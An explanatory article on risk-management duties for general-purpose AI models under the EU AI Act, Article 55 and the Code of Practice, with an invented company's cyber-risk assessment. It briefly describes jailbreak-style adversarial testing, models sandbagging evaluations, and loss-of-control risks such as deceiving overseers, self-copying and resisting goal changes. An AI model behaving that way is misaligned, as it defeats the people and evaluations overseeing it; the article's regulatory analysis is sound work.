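# Risk-management obligations for general-purpose AI models

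## What general-purpose AI models are and how risk-management duties for them arose

A general-purpose AI model is one that can carry out many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Risk-management duties require the companies that develop such models to find out what serious harm a model could do, reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and report on it to a public authority. The most detailed set of duties is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies across the 27 member states. California, New York and South Korea have since passed their own laws, and many developers have made voluntary promises about managing these risks.

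### The model and the system

Suppose a company trains a language model that three products use. The company offers a chatbot. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision. A medical supplier builds a hospital tool that reads the notes of patients arriving at an emergency department and suggests whom a doctor should see first. All three products send their inputs to the same trained parameters (the "weights") and get text back. They differ in their interfaces, standing instructions, available data and tools, and users.

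In the Act's vocabulary, the shared part is a model and each finished product is an AI system. This distinction comes from the recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs that precede a regulation's articles and guide their interpretation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model is an essential component of a system, but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the same reasoning to agents on its help pages, where it says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has some form of interface.

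*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches the market. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Because the definition gives companies little they can measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test based on training computation and on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only models the weather still falls outside the definition, however much computation went into training it, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

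The distinction between a model and a system determines which duties each company has. A "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The medical supplier is therefore the provider of a system, and the company that trained the model is the provider of the model. That company is the provider of both the model and the system for its own chatbot, so it has both sets of duties there.

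### Why rules about use fit such a model badly

European product law usually starts from what a product is for. The Act's rules on systems do the same, relying on "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview groups systems into four levels of risk on this basis. The Act bans social scoring. Software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers is high-risk and carries heavy duties, while most other systems carry light duties or none. This approach works well enough for a program that sorts job applications, since its maker knows what it will do, to whom, and with what data.

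The developer of the model in the example knows none of that. It could truthfully describe the intended purpose as "general assistance", but a regulator would learn nothing from that. The medical supplier has a definite purpose for the model but did not train it. It cannot inspect the training data or repair a fault that began there, and it depends on the developer to learn what the model does badly.

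Some dangers also arise outside any intended use. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, a criminal can use that skill through the chatbot or the coding agent, even though neither seller meant to offer it. Under product-by-product review, every seller would have to assess the same ability, and none could remove it from the model's weights. A defect in the shared model would also appear in every product at once.

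How a model is used still matters. The medical supplier knows that a tired nurse may follow the tool's ranking without question, and it can build in a check. The model's developer cannot foresee that, and if it has released the weights for download, it may not even know that the hospital tool exists. Duties on models can reasonably cover only what a developer can know and control, so the Act keeps its rules on systems and adds rules on models.

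### The ordinary cycle of risk management

The risk-management duties for AI models are based on a method that engineers used for dangerous products long before AI. The designer of a passenger lift, for example, starts by *identifying* what could go wrong, such as a rope snapping or the doors opening onto an empty shaft. The designer then *analyses* how often ropes of this kind fail and what happens to the passengers when one does. (The Act likewise defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.) Next, the designer *judges* the result against a level of safety fixed beforehand. A car hanging from a single rope doesn't meet that level, so the designer *reduces* the risk by using several ropes that can each hold the full load and a brake that grips the guide rails if the car drops too fast, then repeats the analysis to see how much risk remains. Once the lift is in service,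 inspectors *monitor* it for wear. The owner *reports* any serious accident, and designers may return to the first step because of what investigators learn.

The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a lift, which has one job and more than a century of recorded failures. Nobody can list everything a language model might do, and the Act's drafters acknowledged in recital 111, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. Developers also keep changing models after release. The European Commission therefore treats assessment as continuous. It considers a model's life to begin with the large training run that creates its general abilities, and treats anything the same provider later does to the model as part of that life. Lighter checks can run all the time, with more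 thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

### How the EU came to regulate models

The Commission designed its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act around the uses of AI systems. The proposal had no category for general-purpose models, and it left component suppliers and the makers of final systems to settle by contract what information they would share.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was the first to see the gap. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the chronology of European Sources Online. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The Council proposed a new category, the "general purpose AI system", with duties close to those for high-risk systems. Providers that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith would be exempt. The category was very wide and included ordinary speech and image recognition, which are narrow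 tools useful in many settings.

The European Parliament also proposed rules for the models used as components of AI systems. It adopted its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The text used the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined two years earlier for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Every provider of a foundation model would have had to assess and manage its risks, govern its training data, meet set levels of safety and cybersecurity, and register the model. Similarly, the Parliament added a system's general capabilities "independent of its intended purpose" to the factors for deciding whether to put a new kind of system on the high-risk list.

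Negotiations between the institutions nearly failed over how to regulate foundation models. *The AI Act is coming*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that Germany, France and Italy opposed the Parliament's strict approach on 10 November 2023, and that the Council leaned towards self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a provisional compromise in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes it as close to a Commission proposal that fell between the graduated rules favoured by Spain, which held the Council presidency, and the codes that the three governments wanted instead of rules. The full deal, reached on 9 December, put transparency duties on foundation models in general and, according to *AI Act* in the legal journal eucrim, a stricter regime on "high impact" ones.

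The final Act includes parts of both sides' positions. The Parliament kept binding duties on models, though the duty to manage risk was narrowed from all foundation models to the most capable. The governments that had wanted codes got a code as one way of meeting the duties. The final text also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

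### The two tiers

The lower tier covers almost everyone. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
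- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on an official template.

The first two duties do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission points out, open weights do not necessarily reveal much about the training data. A licence that allows only non-commercial research, or that requires a further licence above a certain number of users, does not qualify as free and open-source.

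Risk-management duties apply only in the upper tier, to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers in the lower tier do not have to decide whether their models are too dangerous to release. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold, and the Commission can add other models by decision. Providers of upper-tier models must meet all the lower-tier obligations, with no open-source exemption. Under Article 55, they must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

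A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. If the hospital tool ranks patients wrongly because its supplier connected it to an incomplete database, the fault is serious but not systemic, because it lies in one system and a much weaker model would have shared it. Help with building a chemical weapon, by contrast, can be a systemic risk. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission notice, gives as examples cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, the harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Recital 110 has a longer list, which includes major accidents, models that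 copy themselves, discrimination and damage to democratic processes.

### How the layers of EU rules relate

A provider that wants to know what it must do will find four kinds of text, with very different legal force.

The Act itself is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, general editor of this scholarly guide, said that many of the Act's most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

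The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rank below the Act and do not bind providers. But they explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, so a company that departs from them should expect to have to defend its own interpretation.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, contains specific measures for carrying out the duties, while the guidelines cover who has them and when. Signing the Code is voluntary. If a company signs, the Commission will focus on whether it follows the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the rest.

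The Code is a stopgap until harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard, are available. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, while following the Code gives no such presumption. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

### The timetable

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, but it said they were still binding. It expected any company then training a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it within two weeks.

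The Commission began enforcement through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since the Commission counts later work by the same provider as part of the same model, an updated version of an old model appears to keep the later deadline. Providers need not retrain these models where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

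In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the 2027 date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms, but delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as emergency triage. The duties for general-purpose models, which were a late addition to the Act, therefore apply before much of what was originally planned. The developer in the example already answers to the AI Office, while the medical supplier has about a year before its own high-risk duties begin.

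### Four views of how to build the duties

Few participants in the debate deny that somebody should manage these risks, but they disagree about what the law should add. Supporters of binding duties want a public authority that can demand risk assessments and penalise inadequate ones, as in the EU. Others would let each developer write its own safety framework but require it to publish and follow that framework, roughly as California and New York have done. Those who favour voluntary commitments and technical standards doubt that legislators can define good practice while the science is still changing. Some critics accept the case for duties but think the present ones cover too few kinds of harm, focusing too much on catastrophe and too little on discrimination and other injuries that people already suffer.

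## The case for binding duties, and what Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a fault in one model can affect many products. Thousands of firms may build on the same model, most of them without ever inspecting it. If a user can get the model to explain how to disable a water-treatment plant, the same weakness may exist in the developer's chatbot, in coding agents and hospital tools built on the model, and in any product built on it later. This worry is older than language models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites a 2003 OECD report, which observed that closer technological connections help people respond to dangers but also give accidents, diseases and malicious acts more ways to spread.

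The developer is also the only party that can fix such a fault where it starts. The medical supplier can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but it usually can't test a version with the safeguards removed, which is often the best way to find out what a model can do. In principle the supplier could demand such tests by contract, much as the Commission's 2021 proposal left component suppliers and system makers to settle such matters between themselves. Supporters of a duty reply that a small firm has little bargaining power over one of a handful of developers, and that the victims of a cyberattack have no contract with anyone involved.

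Competition is another reason for binding duties. Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same month, and one spends eight weeks looking for ways the model could help a criminal. That developer bears the full cost of the delay and loses customers to its rival, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Both companies might prefer that both test, but neither can bring that about alone. A promise to test doesn't solve this, because a company that falls behind can drop the promise. A law that binds both removes the competitive disadvantage of testing.

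This last argument is strongest for harm to outsiders. Customers will leave a developer whose model invents invoices, so developers already have some commercial reason to fix that fault. Customers have much less reason to leave a developer whose model might help somebody else build a weapon. The argument also depends on the law covering all the serious competitors. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a developer that stays out of that market can ignore the Act.

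### What makes a risk "systemic"

The Act addresses these arguments in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and that definition determines much of what a provider must look for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the definition.

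A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a model that matched the best in 2024 may now be far behind, though it is no less useful to a criminal than it was then. The phrase "specific to" can also be read in two ways. A strict reading excludes disinformation, because even quite small models can write convincing false news stories and the risk therefore exists without any advanced capability. On a looser reading, it is enough that a stronger model makes the harm much more likely or worse. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include harmful manipulation and damage to fundamental rights, which fits the looser reading better.

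The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health or safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. A moderate fault in a model with a hundred million users might therefore qualify through reach alone. The foreseeability standard means that a provider can't wait until someone is harmed, but it doesn't have to anticipate harm that nobody could have predicted. Taken literally, the reference to the EU market excludes harm that falls entirely outside Europe.

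Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain that runs from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products. This wording fits a security flaw inherited by every product built on the model, but it is a poor fit for a terrorist who gets help directly from the developer's own chatbot, because that chain is very short. The Commission still counts chemical and biological incidents as systemic risks, so it evidently reads the phrase broadly.

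The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a narrower meaning. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, quotes a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott: the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts, with most of the parts failing together. In the 2008 mortgage crisis, for example, the danger came from inside the system, as one bank's failure dragged down the next. The AI Act's definition also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. This makes the category much broader. One taxonomy that Carey cites, by Uuk and colleagues, lists thirteen potential causes of systemic risk and fifty supporting factors.

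Carey concludes that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do, rather than for anything measurable, and that companies end up deciding what it covers. This is hard to fault as a reading of Article 3(65) alone, which gives no figure for "significant" or "at scale". It is less convincing as an account of the whole regime, because the Commission can disagree with a company's choices and the Code of Practice lists risks that every signatory must examine. Carey objects to the legal category but does not want the models left unregulated.

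### The four duties

Article 55(1) contains four short clauses. Recitals 114 and 115 add some non-binding detail, and SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reprints them beside the article.

**Clause (a)** requires the provider to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, people or other programs act as attackers. They split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, present it as fiction, or give the model tools and a goal and observe how it pursues that goal. Because the evaluation must reflect the state of the art, the provider has to update its methods as the field advances.

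The clause does not specify a protocol, a number of tests, a pass mark or when the testing must happen. Recital 114 partly addresses the timing by calling for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" the model's first placing on the market. It also refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so the text doesn't settle whether outsiders must take part.

**Clause (b)** is the broadest duty. It requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Because the clause covers "possible" risks, nobody has to prove the danger first. "Use" includes use inside other companies' products. The provider must examine the sources of a risk as well as the harm itself. For a biological attack, the sources might include virology papers in the training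 data, the model's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, and a filter that users can easily get around.

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not set the level at which they may stop. A provider that cut the chance of a disaster from one in ten to one in eleven would have mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word, though no regulator would accept that. The risks must also be "at Union level", which could describe their size, or could mean that the provider makes one assessment for the whole EU instead of one for each of the 27 member states. Recital 114 describes the work as continuous and gives examples of how to organise it: governance processes that make someone accountable, monitoring after release, and cooperation with other companies along the AI value chain. Since these are only examples, a provider could propose other arrangements.

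Clause (c) requires the provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The provider must report "without undue delay", but the clause sets no deadline in days.

The definition of a serious incident leaves a larger gap. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 applies the term to models without adapting it. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, most people would call that a serious incident, even though no system had malfunctioned and none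 of the four results had followed. The Code of Practice covers such cases and sets deadlines for reporting them.

Suppose instead that a patient dies because the hospital tool ranked the case too low. The death clearly qualifies, but the model's developer may not know about it unless the medical supplier tells them. Recital 115 ties the developer's duty to incidents that the "development or use of the model" causes, so someone has to work out whether the model or the supplier's database caused the death. The phrase "keep track" suggests that the developer should have some way of finding out about such cases and can't just wait to be told.

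**Clause (d)** requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers locks on the server room as well as passwords. The clause exists because most safeguards sit around the weights or are added in the final stage of training, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

The clause requires adequate protection but does not specify against which attackers, and keeping out an amateur hacker costs far less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Recital 115 lists threats a provider should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, and the "circumvention of safety measures". The last seems to cover ordinary users who trick a model into ignoring its rules, which few security departments would have considered part of their job. The recital also suggests securing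 weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and adds that protection should suit the circumstances and the risks.

All four clauses are more open-ended than Article 9, which will govern the hospital tool as a high-risk system. Under Article 9, the supplier must test the tool before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 55 contains none of these requirements. But it covers a wider range of risks, because Article 9 is limited to those the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

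Much of the difference is justified. A supplier can set an acceptable error rate for a tool that sorts patients because everyone knows what the tool is for, but nobody can do the same for a model that might be used for anything. Any test that legislators had written into the Act in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But without a fixed test, a provider can't tell from Article 55 alone whether it has done enough. The commentary that the Institute for Law & AI helped to launch in April 2026 starts with this chapter and is meant to set out the best arguments for each reading where the text is ambiguous.

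### Open-source models

Releasing a model as open source does not lift these duties. Articles 53 and 54 exempt open-source providers from some documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU, but neither exemption covers models with systemic risk. Article 55 has no exemption. Article 2(12) takes most open-source AI *systems* outside the Act, but it does not mention models.

The distinction makes sense given the purpose of the exemptions. If a developer publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, other companies can learn much of what they would have learned from the documentation. But publication does not in itself make a biological attack less likely, and may make one more likely.

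The duties are harder to carry out for an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, see most of what users do with them, or stop someone from training the safeguards away. Most of the mitigation therefore has to happen before release. A developer that discovers a grave risk a month later can do little except warn people and withdraw its own copy. Protecting the weights from theft also matters little once they are published. The Act has no lighter or adapted version of Article 55 for this situation. A strong argument for the duty in the case of closed models is that only the provider can change the model, but this is no longer true of an open-weight model once it is released.

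### Three ways to comply

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they meet the duties. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, follow a harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. For the third option, a company might use its own safety framework and supporting evidence, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

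Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, this presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must show that the company does *not* comply. If the AI Office thinks a developer's adversarial testing was too thin, but the developer followed a harmonised standard that covers such testing, the Office has to prove that the testing still fell short of the Act. Following the Code gives the developer good evidence in its favour, but the Office doesn't start by presuming compliance. The presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on cybersecurity would create no presumption about incident reporting.

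Adherence to the Code does not earn a presumption of conformity, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) correctly states. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, said that compliance with the codes would serve as a "presumption of conformity" until standards arrived. The mistake is understandable, because Article 55(2) treats codes and standards in neighbouring sentences, and the original Act let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union", which makes a code sound like more than evidence of compliance.

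The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice. In recital 41 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and the Council explained that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties and publish its conclusion, and providers may rely on a code that it has found adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, and the recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns representatives, almost certainly in error for Article 55(2).

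The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 55. They also did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026).

### Where the standards stand

No harmonised standard for the Article 55 duties exists or is close to completion. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have had a joint committee on AI since June 2021, but the European Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, covering ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

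Even that work is late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the boards of both bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025, which included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted one of them, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission must still check each standard against the Act and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal before any presumption of conformity arises.

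The Commission has chosen to wait before starting on standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that it wanted to test the Code in practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but again only for high-risk systems. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the whole European standards system, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes as a way to make it faster and give smaller companies more of a voice. Faster procedures would help with general-purpose models only after someone had requested a standard for them.

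Waiting is defensible while testing methods change every few months, because a standard written too early could make a poor method official. But the duties have applied since August 2025. If the 2030 estimate is right, even careful developers will go more than four years without the presumption, and will have to follow the Code or persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

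## How the EU Code of Practice turns the duty into steps

Until harmonised standards exist, the Code of Practice is the only official text that providers can use to work out what Article 55 means in practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four clauses of Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the full text. A company that signs this chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, takes on all ten commitments.

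The Code contains few numbers. Most measures call for whatever is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Many also require methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary places this above "best practice", meaning the methods that providers accept as the best, so a company can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too. A company may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

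A fictional company, Tarnfield, shows how the steps fit together. It has 2,000 employees and sells access to its models over the internet without releasing the weights. In the spring of 2027 it is training T4, its first model large enough to count as having systemic risk, and T4 is proving very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Tarnfield's dates, scores and thresholds are invented, but the deadlines are the Code's, assuming it isn't amended before then.

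### The framework

On Monday 7 June 2027, Tarnfield notifies the Commission that T4 will pass the Act's computation threshold. Its first document, the safety framework, is due by 5 July, four weeks after the notification, or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. Tarnfield must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of its management approving the framework.

The framework is a policy for all the company's models and need not contain any findings about T4. It describes in general terms how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must also include:

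- the trigger points at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, such as a certain amount of training computation or each widening of access;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the risk tiers, and the safeguards that each tier calls for;
- a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and how;
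- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the company will update the framework.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but Tarnfield has to state its assumptions. Forecasting makes the company think about its next safeguards before it needs them, which matters because some, such as secure data centres, take longer to build than a model takes to train.

Under the framework, Tarnfield carries out two kinds of assessment. It runs light tests, many of them automated, throughout the model's life. It also carries out full assessments, which follow the ordinary risk-management cycle and start again if the company finds a risk unacceptable. Tarnfield must complete a full assessment before it releases T4 and repeat it after certain later changes, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

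Tarnfield must also review the framework every 12 months, counting from T4's release, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework has stopped working. A serious incident at another company with a similar model could be such a reason. The review must cover whether the framework suits the models Tarnfield expects to build over the next year, and whether Tarnfield has followed it. Tarnfield must record every departure from the framework and the reason for it. Some developers have adopted similar terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which commits the company to reviewing both questions at least once a year.

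### Finding the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is like:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks arise when a model helps to cause an attack or accident, for instance by making one much easier for people who lack the skills, or by making its effects much worse.
- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model that deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
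- *Cyber offence* covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation* is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions.

Tarnfield therefore has to assess biological risk even though it built T4 mainly for programmers. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the list is a compromise between drafters who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and others who wanted to give equal weight to harms such as violations of fundamental rights.

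The company identifies other risks through its own search, which starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It must also consider research, incidents involving similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has published or passed on.

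The company then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. To count as systemic, a risk must have the three features in the Act's definition. The Code adds six features that strengthen the case, such as harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, harm that is hard to reverse, and large-scale harm that only a few people could cause. The sources include the model's capabilities, its behavioral tendencies, and the conditions of its use, such as the tools it can access and the number of people who use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that several of these sources apply closely to agents, including the ability to learn new tasks and collusion with other AI systems.

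Tarnfield adds one risk of its own, very large-scale theft of personal data, because T4 could let a small group attack thousands of companies at once. It considers T4's electricity use but leaves it out because it judges that the harm does not depend on T4's advanced abilities. Under the Code, the company makes the first judgement, though the AI Office could disagree.

For each risk, Tarnfield then writes scenarios. In one, criminals with little technical skill use T4 to break into a regional water company and demand a ransom. Under the Code, Tarnfield can decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

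### Analysing each risk

The analysis has five parts, and a company may have to go back and forth between them.

The company gathers *model-independent information*, meaning useful information that doesn't come from testing the model. Tarnfield studies past attacks on water companies, interviews people who defend such networks, and looks at what models already on the market can do. This work comes early because it shapes the tests. If most attackers get in through stolen passwords, a test that covers only rare software faults will be of little use for assessing the scenario.

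*Model evaluations*, the tests themselves, must be accurate in the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and repeatable by others. They must also bring out everything the model can do, which evaluators call "elicitation". If a tester only asks T4 to attack a network, T4 may refuse, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Tarnfield's testers have to be at least as good at getting results from T4 as the criminals in the scenario would be. They might retrain a copy so that it stops refusing, connect it to hacking tools and let it work for longer. They also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

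Tarnfield builds 50 simulated networks, cut off from the internet, with the defences of a well-protected company. T4 breaks into nine of them on its own. In a separate trial, volunteers with little training use a version of T4 without safeguards to break into simpler networks that similar volunteers can't break into without T4.

In *risk modelling*, the company traces how the model's abilities could lead to harm. In the water company scenario, T4 would help attackers a great deal with getting into the network and moving around it, but hardly at all with collecting the ransom without being caught. The company then makes a *risk estimate*, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Under the Code, this estimate can be a number, a score such as "moderate", or a grid entry such as "unlikely, high impact". Tarnfield could therefore give its estimate in two or three words, but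 it would still have to explain how it reached them.

*Post-market monitoring* starts at release and continues until the company retires the model. Methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report faults, and watching online forums and known malicious software for signs of misuse. A company that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too.

The company must also give independent researchers free and adequate access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to that version's written reasoning if there is any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It sets and publishes the criteria for selecting researchers. It may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

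### Outside evaluators before release

A company must have qualified outside evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The Code's glossary requires these evaluators to be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. They also need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and good information security. Like the company's own testers, they must have adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards.

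The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The other applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses the second exception must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

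Tarnfield opens a public call for evaluators on 5 July and closes it on 30 July. The evaluators it chooses work from 9 August to 3 September. That is 20 business days, which is enough for most risks and methods under the Code. They use better tools than Tarnfield's own team, and T4 breaks into 13 of the 50 networks, up from nine.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code requires each company to set and justify its own acceptable level of risk. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers. The tiers must refer to what the model can do, though they can also take account of how it tends to behave or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. For other risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable.

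Tarnfield's framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model speeds up the work of a trained security tester. A tier 2 model lets a person with little training break into an ordinary company's network. A tier 3 model can break into at least 25 of the 50 well-defended networks by itself. The volunteer trial puts T4 in tier 2. If a later model reached tier 3, Tarnfield would have to write a fourth tier, because the top tier must be one the model has not reached.

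The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to reach a decision. Under Tarnfield's framework, a tier 2 model is acceptable if it has working filters, identity checks on customers and well-protected weights. A tier 3 model is acceptable only if its strongest features are restricted to vetted security firms. The Code does not state that these are the right conditions, and critics consider its guidance insufficiently detailed. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code does not adequately explain how to turn requirements such as measurable tiers into a working risk management system.

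A safety margin is needed because the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of what it can do, and the safeguards may fail. Tarnfield sets its margin by treating any model that breaks into 15 networks as if it had reached tier 3. The outside evaluators found that T4 could enter four networks the company's own team had missed, which shows why Tarnfield needs a margin. T4's total of 13 networks is still slightly below the threshold.

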